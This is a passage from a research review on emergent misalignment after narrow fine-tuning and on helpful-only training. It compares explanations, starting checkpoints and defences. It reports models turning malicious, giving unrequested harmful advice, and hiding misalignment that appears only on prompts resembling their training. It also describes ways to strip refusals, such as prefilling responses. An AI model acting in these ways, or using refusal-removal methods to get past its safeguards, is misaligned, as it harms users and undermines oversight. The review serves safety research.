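That result is weaker than it looks because the direction contains every average difference between a base model and an assistant, including the habit of answering questions. Measuring along one direction also misses movement in all the others, so a model could get closer to the base model on this measure while becoming quite different from it overall. In Zhang and colleagues' behavioural comparison, misaligned models usually behaved differently from the pretrained model, although their scores on the same questions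 were partly correlated.

Another of Giordani's experiments compared the changes that training would make for insecure code with and without an educational reason in the prompt. He reports that these changes were often unrelated or opposed, even though the code was identical. But he subtracted an average before comparing them, apparently one taken over both datasets. If the two datasets are the same size and have average changes $a$ and $b$, subtracting the overall average leaves

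$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b - \frac{a+b}{2} = -\frac{a-b}{2}$$

These are exact opposites whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. The experiment shows that the prompt affects what the model would learn, but it doesn't show that one kind of training reverses the other.

Models without safety training can also become misaligned after narrow training, which would not be expected if lost safety training were the whole cause. In tests, the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, and the helpful-only o3-mini became more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart. Betley and colleagues (2026) also found apparent emergent misalignment in a pretrained model.

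A broader version of the theory is that even a helpful-only model has learned to be a pleasant assistant, and that bad training erases this too. The weakened assistant features fit this version, but losing the assistant doesn't seem to be enough to explain the misalignment. If it were, suppressing those features should have made GPT-4o strongly misaligned, but for many of them it had only a limited effect.

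Forgetting also doesn't easily explain how quickly good behaviour can return. Wang and colleagues restored it in a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Ordinary code teaches nothing about murder or fraud, so the model had probably kept most of what it had learned about them. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about the speed of such recoveries, because nearly immediate realignment in its experiments depended largely on differences in response length between the good and bad data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could still move models back and forth between alignment and misalignment.

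Using artificial tasks, Askin and colleagues varied how often pretraining contained the answers labelled as misaligned, from 32.5% to 100% of the time. All the models then learned the "aligned" answers before a short period of bad training. If bad training simply uncovered what the models had learned in pretraining, the misaligned answers should have spread further in models pretrained on more of them. For the easy task, the share made little difference, though artificial tasks are only modest evidence about language models.

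Losing safety training probably contributes in some cases. For instance, it is a natural explanation for refusals that weaken after fine-tuning on harmless data. But it doesn't explain why models that never had safety training can become malicious.

### Shared chat markers and similar prompts

Other explanations focus on what the training prompts share with later ones. The Piggyback Hypothesis, proposed in 2026, is that chat-template tokens, the markers that appear in every conversation, carry behaviour from one topic to another. If training on answers about cars changes how the model processes the marker before an answer, that change will also be present when it answers a question about marriage.

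OpenAI's assistant feature offers some indirect support. It is most active on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant message, where it is also the most active feature. Its activity fell more than any other feature's during bad training, so part of the change seems to occur at a point that all conversations share. But the feature is also active on many other tokens, so this doesn't show that the marker transmits the misalignment.

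Vetter and colleagues tried to trace misalignment back to pretraining text by searching a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful persona features. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model had turned it into requests and responses. This fits the Piggyback Hypothesis if the markers matter, but the persona account explains it equally well, because a model can learn little about the assistant's character from a story about a villain.

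The question-and-answer form of the training data may matter more than a language model's phrasing. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. Even the most popular answers had some effect, so bad content may not explain all of the misalignment.

Chat markers can't be necessary for all emergent misalignment, because Schreiber and Goldstein found it using unfinished sentences with no chat format. Markers also can't explain why educational prompts prevented misalignment, since those prompts used the same format as the ones that didn't prevent it.

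In Li and colleagues' account, misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured this resemblance in the model before the bad training, which they call the base model even though it is generally an assistant. If $a_x$ is the activation for a prompt $x$ and $c$ is the average activation for the training prompts, the distance between them is

$$D(x) = 1 - \cos(a_x, c)$$

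The team collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and scored each fine-tuned model's answers for evil. Prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts weren't already producing worse answers.

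The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best correlation. Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, and such prompts may simply allow more harmful answers. The team found no strong relationship of this kind for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain every result.

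They also prompted models to be evil, without any training. This time distance made no difference, and the team concludes that emergent misalignment is fundamentally unlike a change of persona. That rules out a version of the persona account in which bad training switches the model to one evil character everywhere, but not one in which the character appears more readily in some contexts than others. A person who lies to customers may be honest at home, and a model could learn something similar from examples that all concern customers.

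### Obedience, indifference or malice?

Helpful-only training differs from most of these experiments because its users ask for the harmful content. An assistant that answers the burglary question from earlier sections might be obedient and do whatever its user says. It might instead be indifferent to what happens to the neighbour, or malicious and glad to see the neighbour robbed.

These characters behave differently in other situations. An obedient assistant should give good advice about the stained shirt and remain kind to a user in distress who hasn't asked for anything harmful. An indifferent one would also give good advice about the shirt, but might miss signs that someone is in danger. A malicious one might recommend a treatment that ruins the shirt.

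Under the persona formula, bad car advice favours a malicious character over a helpful one, so enough examples can outweigh the starting odds. But all three characters would answer the burglary question, so training on such answers makes a careful, refusing character less likely without changing the relative odds of the three. The starting checkpoint could therefore matter more for helpful-only training than for training on bad advice.

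The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if training removes the careful character completely.

| Starting model | Careful | Obedient | Indifferent | Malicious | Malicious after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Aligned, first case | 96% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Aligned, second case | 96% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 25% |

The two aligned models refuse equally often at first, but one ends up less malicious than the base model and the other ends up more malicious. The first case could arise if safety training suppresses cruelty more strongly than obedience. The second could arise if the model has learned that respectable assistants refuse such requests and that those that comply are usually jailbroken. The toxic persona feature's response to jailbreaks makes the second case plausible, but no measurement shows which case is more realistic.

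Real training data can also separate the characters through the tone of answers and the way ordinary requests are handled. A businesslike list of steps is better evidence of obedience than a gleeful one. If an obedient assistant gives good advice about the shirt 95% of the time and a malicious one 20% of the time, each good answer in the data divides the odds of malice relative to obedience by almost five. Good answers do little to separate obedience from indifference.

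The user's stated purpose also matters. Educational prompts made insecure code look like reasonable help, but a request to enter a neighbour's house unnoticed makes the harmful purpose fairly clear. Complying suggests at least some indifference to the victim. Helpful-only data therefore probably fall between the educational examples, which didn't cause broad misalignment, and the unrequested security holes, which did. Researchers could test this by training on the same harmful answers with two sets of prompts, one giving legitimate reasons and one giving openly malicious reasons.

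The helpful-only GPT-4o doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It gave suicide advice that nobody had requested, which goes beyond obedience, but it showed no general malice. If it was just applying a learned response too widely, as Wang and colleagues suspect, it may not have had a consistent character.

These possibilities would be hard to distinguish with a single misalignment score, but easier with the eight separate behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measure. Obedience should mainly increase compliance with dangerous requests, while malice should also increase hostility towards humans. Indifference would be harder to identify, although more false statements or flattery might be a sign of it.

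### What would happen to a base model?

When the explanations are applied to helpful-only training, they give different predictions for the two starting points.

| Explanation | Starting from a base model | Starting from an aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Change of persona | Depends on which compliant characters the base model tends to write | Depends on which compliant characters remain likely after safety training |
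| Easier general solution | The model learns to comply on every subject, with fewer refusals to overcome | Compliance also spreads to every subject, but from a lower starting level |
| Lost safety training | Little changes, because there is little to lose | Behaviour moves towards that of the base model |
| Shared chat markers | The behaviour becomes tied to whatever format the training uses | The behaviour becomes tied to markers the model already links with the assistant |
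| Similar prompts | Spreads mostly to requests the base model represents as similar | Spreads mostly to requests the aligned model represents as similar |

The prediction based on lost safety training has the most evidence against it. Some of Schreiber and Goldstein's base models became significantly misaligned after training on insecure code, as did the pretrained model that Betley and colleagues tested. Safety training can still affect how misaligned a model becomes, but a model can become misaligned without ever having had it.

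Some of the parts that the persona account requires have been found in base models. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder was trained on a base model's activations, and Marks and colleagues cite a study in which pretrained models already had a direction for characters resembling an assistant. But it is still an inference that helpful-only training would activate a malicious character in a base model, or do so more easily than in an aligned one. A better-behaved base model would not necessarily be protected, since none of Tice and colleagues' pretraining mixtures was consistently better than the others after bad training. However, their models had gone through assistant training first.

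The prediction about general compliance, which does not cover malice, has reasonable support for aligned models. For example, Kabir and Tiganj's models complied with many kinds of harmful request after training on a single kind. Extending the prediction to base models is a fairly safe inference, since helpful-only data usually cover many subjects anyway.

The last two predictions are more speculative for base models. Many had chat transcripts in their pretraining data, so the markers may not be new to them. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, which suggests that the shirt question would be far from the training data in either model. If distance matters as much as Li and colleagues think, the side effects should be strongest on requests that are almost harmful, whichever checkpoint training starts from.

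Researchers could test several of these predictions together by giving a base model and its aligned counterpart the same helpful-only training and recording the persona and assistant features throughout. Testing both models with and without chat markers would show whether the new behaviour depends on the format. Asking harmless questions that resemble the training data to varying degrees would show how far the behaviour spreads. If the toxic persona became active in only one of the models, they could suppress it during training and see whether the difference in behaviour disappeared.

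## Which starting checkpoint suits which purpose, and how can side effects be limited?

An aligned model is usually the better starting point for measuring a dangerous capability, because it already has the skills being tested. A base model is often better for studying how training changes behaviour, because it has had less earlier training that could confound the results. Several methods can limit the side effects of fine-tuning, but researchers designed them to keep aligned models aligned, which partly conflicts with removing refusals.

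The table compares the two starts and marks which parts rest on measurements.

| | Base start | Aligned start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Some remain after ordinary fine-tuning (13% to 43% in An and colleagues' models) | Common at first, but further training can bring them close to zero | Measured, in separate studies |
| Assistant skills | The developer has to teach them | Present already, and reinforcement learning can preserve most of them | Measured, but not with the same model and data |
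| Character | Many possible characters, none of them dominant | A trained assistant, whose habits may survive | Mostly reasoned |
| Undisclosed earlier training | Pretraining, which may include chat transcripts | Pretraining and all the assistant training | Follows from how developers build the models |

### Measuring a dangerous capability

A capability test is usually meant to measure what one particular finished model can do. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss went through extensive reinforcement learning on many kinds of task before its release. A helpful-only model built from its base checkpoint would lack the skills gained in that training unless the developer repeated it, so a low score might be weak evidence of what the released model can do.

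Starting from an aligned checkpoint also matches what an outsider could do with published weights, which is why OpenAI did so for gpt-oss. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a base model should also test starting from that model.

A developer that controls the whole training process can also leave out the safety data, as OpenAI did for its helpful-only GPT-4o. The resulting model should have most of the assistant's skills and few refusals to undo. But this requires a second round of post-training, and the helpful-only model could differ from the assistant in more than its refusals.

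Sometimes a helpful-only model isn't needed at all. If a model scores $s$ on a test and refuses a share $r$ of the tasks, its score without refusals must lie in the range

$$s \le s_{\text{no refusals}} \le s + r$$

This assumes that each refusal counts as a failure and that removing refusals changes nothing else. OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the cybersecurity tasks in Wallace and colleagues' study, so refusals could have lowered its score by at most 0.7 percentage points. The team therefore used the ordinary o3 for that comparison. On the biology test where gpt-oss always refused, its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

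Refusals can hide harmless abilities. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed some of the weights from language models. Some of the resulting models refused almost everything that mentioned harmful content, including requests to explain why something was harmful. To get past this "refusal gate", the researchers wrote the start of the response themselves. This takes much less compute than fine-tuning, but a model can still refuse later in its answer.

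### Why a low refusal rate is not enough

A model can answer every request and still lack the skill a test measures. The original gpt-oss never refused Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity tasks. They trained it further on hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model they tested scored 0% unless it received hints. The fine-tuned model often managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and anti-refusal training wouldn't fix these problems.

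A model can also comply without being useful. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts responses to harmless requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. A study of excessive refusals can reasonably count both kinds of compliance as acceptable. In a dangerous-capability test, however, an unhelpful answer could make the model look safer than it is.

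The judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) records "not refused" when a model declines the main request but offers alternatives or general advice. An evaluator therefore needs a separate score for whether an answer to the burglary question would help a burglar.

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to its other behaviour. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues (2026) stress that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests. The helpful-only GPT-4o refused few requests but showed no general malice. Before relying on a helpful-only model, a developer should compare it with the original on ordinary tasks and check its answers to harmless questions.

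### Studying how training changes behaviour

Researchers who want to know what a dataset teaches can be misled by earlier training, which could already have taught the same thing. To reduce this risk, Kim and Kim chose base models for their study of refusals. But they also had to add 1,024 ordinary instruction examples from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset so that the models would learn to act as assistants, and those examples may have taught the models other habits too.

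*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained three released assistants to decline harmful requests and to admit ignorance, in different orders. Models that learned to decline harmful requests first lost a substantial amount of general ability and factual accuracy, while those that learned to admit ignorance first kept both.

This is direct evidence that a model's state before supervised fine-tuning can affect the result, because both versions received the same two kinds of data. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, since changing the order also changes which data came last. For helpful-only research, this means two models trained on the same data may not be equivalent.

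The two questions therefore need different starting checkpoints, since studying how existing safety training breaks down requires an aligned model, but the effects of refusal data are cleaner to study from a base model.

### What several snapshots can reveal

Anthropic tests helpful-only and safety-trained snapshots of the same model during training. Comparing the two at the same stage shows how much refusals lower a score, and comparing snapshots of one kind over time shows how the underlying ability is changing. The invented scores below show why it helps to have both.

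| | Safety-trained | Helpful-only |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 20% | 50% |
| Late snapshot | 25% | 65% |

From the safety-trained scores alone, the model seems to have barely improved, but the helpful-only scores rose by 15 points. A developer with only the early helpful-only snapshot would underestimate the final model by those 15 points. If the helpful-only version did worse than the safety-trained one on harmless tasks, that would suggest that removing refusals had damaged it.

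Reporting the highest score from several snapshots, as Anthropic does for its automated weapons tests, makes testers less likely to miss a capability because of one bad snapshot. It also tends to overstate the model's ability. If four snapshots have the same true ability and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest will be about 5 points too high on average. Such an overestimate is cautious when the purpose is to rule out a danger, but it would distort a study of side effects.

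### Limiting side effects during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to stop narrow training from causing broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistants on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence would prevent misalignment on general questions without stopping the model from learning the narrow task.

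The first defence adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, which the team presumes to be aligned:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta$ is the model being trained, $\theta_0$ is the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. A second defence, LDIFS, instead penalises changes in the model's internal activations.

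Two other defences push the model towards bad behaviour during training. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations, which supplies some of the shift towards evil behaviour that training would otherwise build into the weights. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses an instruction describing the model as an evil, malicious assistant. The developer removes the direction or instruction after training.

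The last approach mixes in ordinary helpful examples. The team tried random examples and also a selection method, which looks for examples that an aligned model predicts well and misaligned models predict badly. For an example $d$, the selection score is

$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the average loss of several misaligned models and $\varepsilon$ stops examples with a tiny aligned loss from dominating.

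The table gives averages across the four datasets for the seven-billion-parameter model. The first and last result columns cover general questions, and the middle one covers the subject of the training data.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general | Bad answers, training subject | Incoherent answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
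| Penalty on internal change (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% random helpful data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected helpful data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Selected helpful data came closest to what the team wanted. Each underlying score is from a single run, so the small differences between the best methods may not be reliable. In the larger, 32-billion-weight model, the selected data still left 4.5% of general answers misaligned, compared with 30.3% without a defence.

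Two of the other methods also clearly hurt performance on harmless tasks. The penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the model from learning an algebra task in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings. The model still learned to answer questions in Faroese without difficulty, so the penalty may mainly block learning that contradicts what the model already does. In a reinforcement learning experiment on school maths, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but adding preventive steering at the strength used above lowered it to 38%. Mixing in helpful data did no harm in that experiment.

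### Would these defences suit helpful-only training?

Kaczér and colleagues' defences were meant for customers' fine-tuning of aligned models, so we have to infer how they would affect helpful-only training. The bad answers on the training subject most closely correspond to compliance with harmful requests, because each is the behaviour shown in its training data. A defence that suppresses those answers might therefore also preserve the refusals that helpful-only training is meant to remove.

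A KL penalty for moving away from an aligned model is the clearest example of a safeguard that can also preserve refusals. Suppose the original model complies with a request 1% of the time and every training example complies. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a compliance rate of 91% if the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{tuned})$ and over 99% if it is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{original})$. With $\lambda = 1$, the rates are about 51% and 28%. A light penalty could therefore leave few refusals, while a heavy one would preserve many.

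The conflict arises because Kaczér and colleagues compute the penalty on the training data, which in this case would be the harmful requests themselves. Applying the penalty only to harmless requests could avoid much of this conflict. It would then discourage the model from changing its advice about the shirt, but not its answer to the burglary question. This proposal is based on how the penalty works, and its success would depend on how well the model separates the two kinds of request.

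When fine-tuning starts from a base model, the original model can't serve as an aligned reference. Penalizing divergence from it would preserve its tendency to continue documents, along with whatever characters it usually writes. The developer could use a finished assistant from the same family as the reference for harmless requests, but then the experiment would no longer show what happens when a base model is fine-tuned without that assistant's influence.

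Preventive steering and inoculation prompting carry a different risk. If the evil direction or instruction already makes an aligned model comply during training, training may change the weights less, and the refusals could return once the developer removes it. Results from Kaczér and colleagues' larger model give some reason for concern, as its rate of bad answers on the training subject was 44% without a defence, 32% with inoculation prompting and 13% with preventive steering. A raw base model would also need some instruction tuning before preventive steering, because the method for finding the evil direction relies on the model following "evil" and "helpful" instructions.

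Mixing in ordinary helpful data looks like the best fit because it doesn't directly oppose compliance. If training starts from a base model, this data would also teach the assistant skills the model lacks. The selection method needs care because many of its top-ranked examples were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues removed these by searching the first ten words for terms such as "sorry" and "cannot". For helpful-only training, this search would miss refusals that consist only of an explanation, the kind Kim and Kim studied.

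Another option is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of performance on the narrow task. In helpful-only training, stopping early might leave the most stubborn refusals in place.

### Repairing a model afterwards

A small amount of good data can help a model that has already become misaligned. Wang and colleagues used no more than 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal even after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

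That last result suggests that good examples from another subject can suppress the broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow behaviour in place. This is encouraging for a developer of a helpful-only model, who wants to keep the narrow behaviour. But writing insecure code is different from answering harmful requests, so the result may not carry over. The misalignment score also discards refusals, so a developer couldn't tell from it whether they had come back.

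Harmless data can also raise a model's misalignment score, though, so a developer should test the particular dataset. Correct synthetic advice and code lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o or left it about the same, but harmless human-written answers could raise it.

Steering can repair a model without further training, but the steering direction must come from an aligned model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then steered it with an honesty direction from the original assistant. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and honesty rose above the original model's level. Honesty may be a suitable target for a helpful-only model because an honest answer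 can still comply with a harmful request.

### When the repair only hides the problem

A model can pass the usual tests after such a repair and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4o, trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned.

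Training on good data after the bad data worked better. After training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the model's misalignment rate with the Python template was 0.41%, though that was still about ten times the rate without the template.

The same study found an exception to the earlier finding that framing requests for insecure code as educational prevents misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on such requests behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned teaching materials and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. In helpful-only training, the user also asks for the harmful content, so a model that behaves well on ordinary questions may still be misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data.

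For a helpful-only model, the equivalent prompts would be harmless questions that sound harmful. For example, someone locked out of their own house might ask how to get in without breaking a window. An obedient assistant should suggest calling a locksmith or checking the back door, regardless of how it would answer a burglar. If its answers became reckless or cruel only on questions like this, a test of questions about stained shirts would miss the problem.
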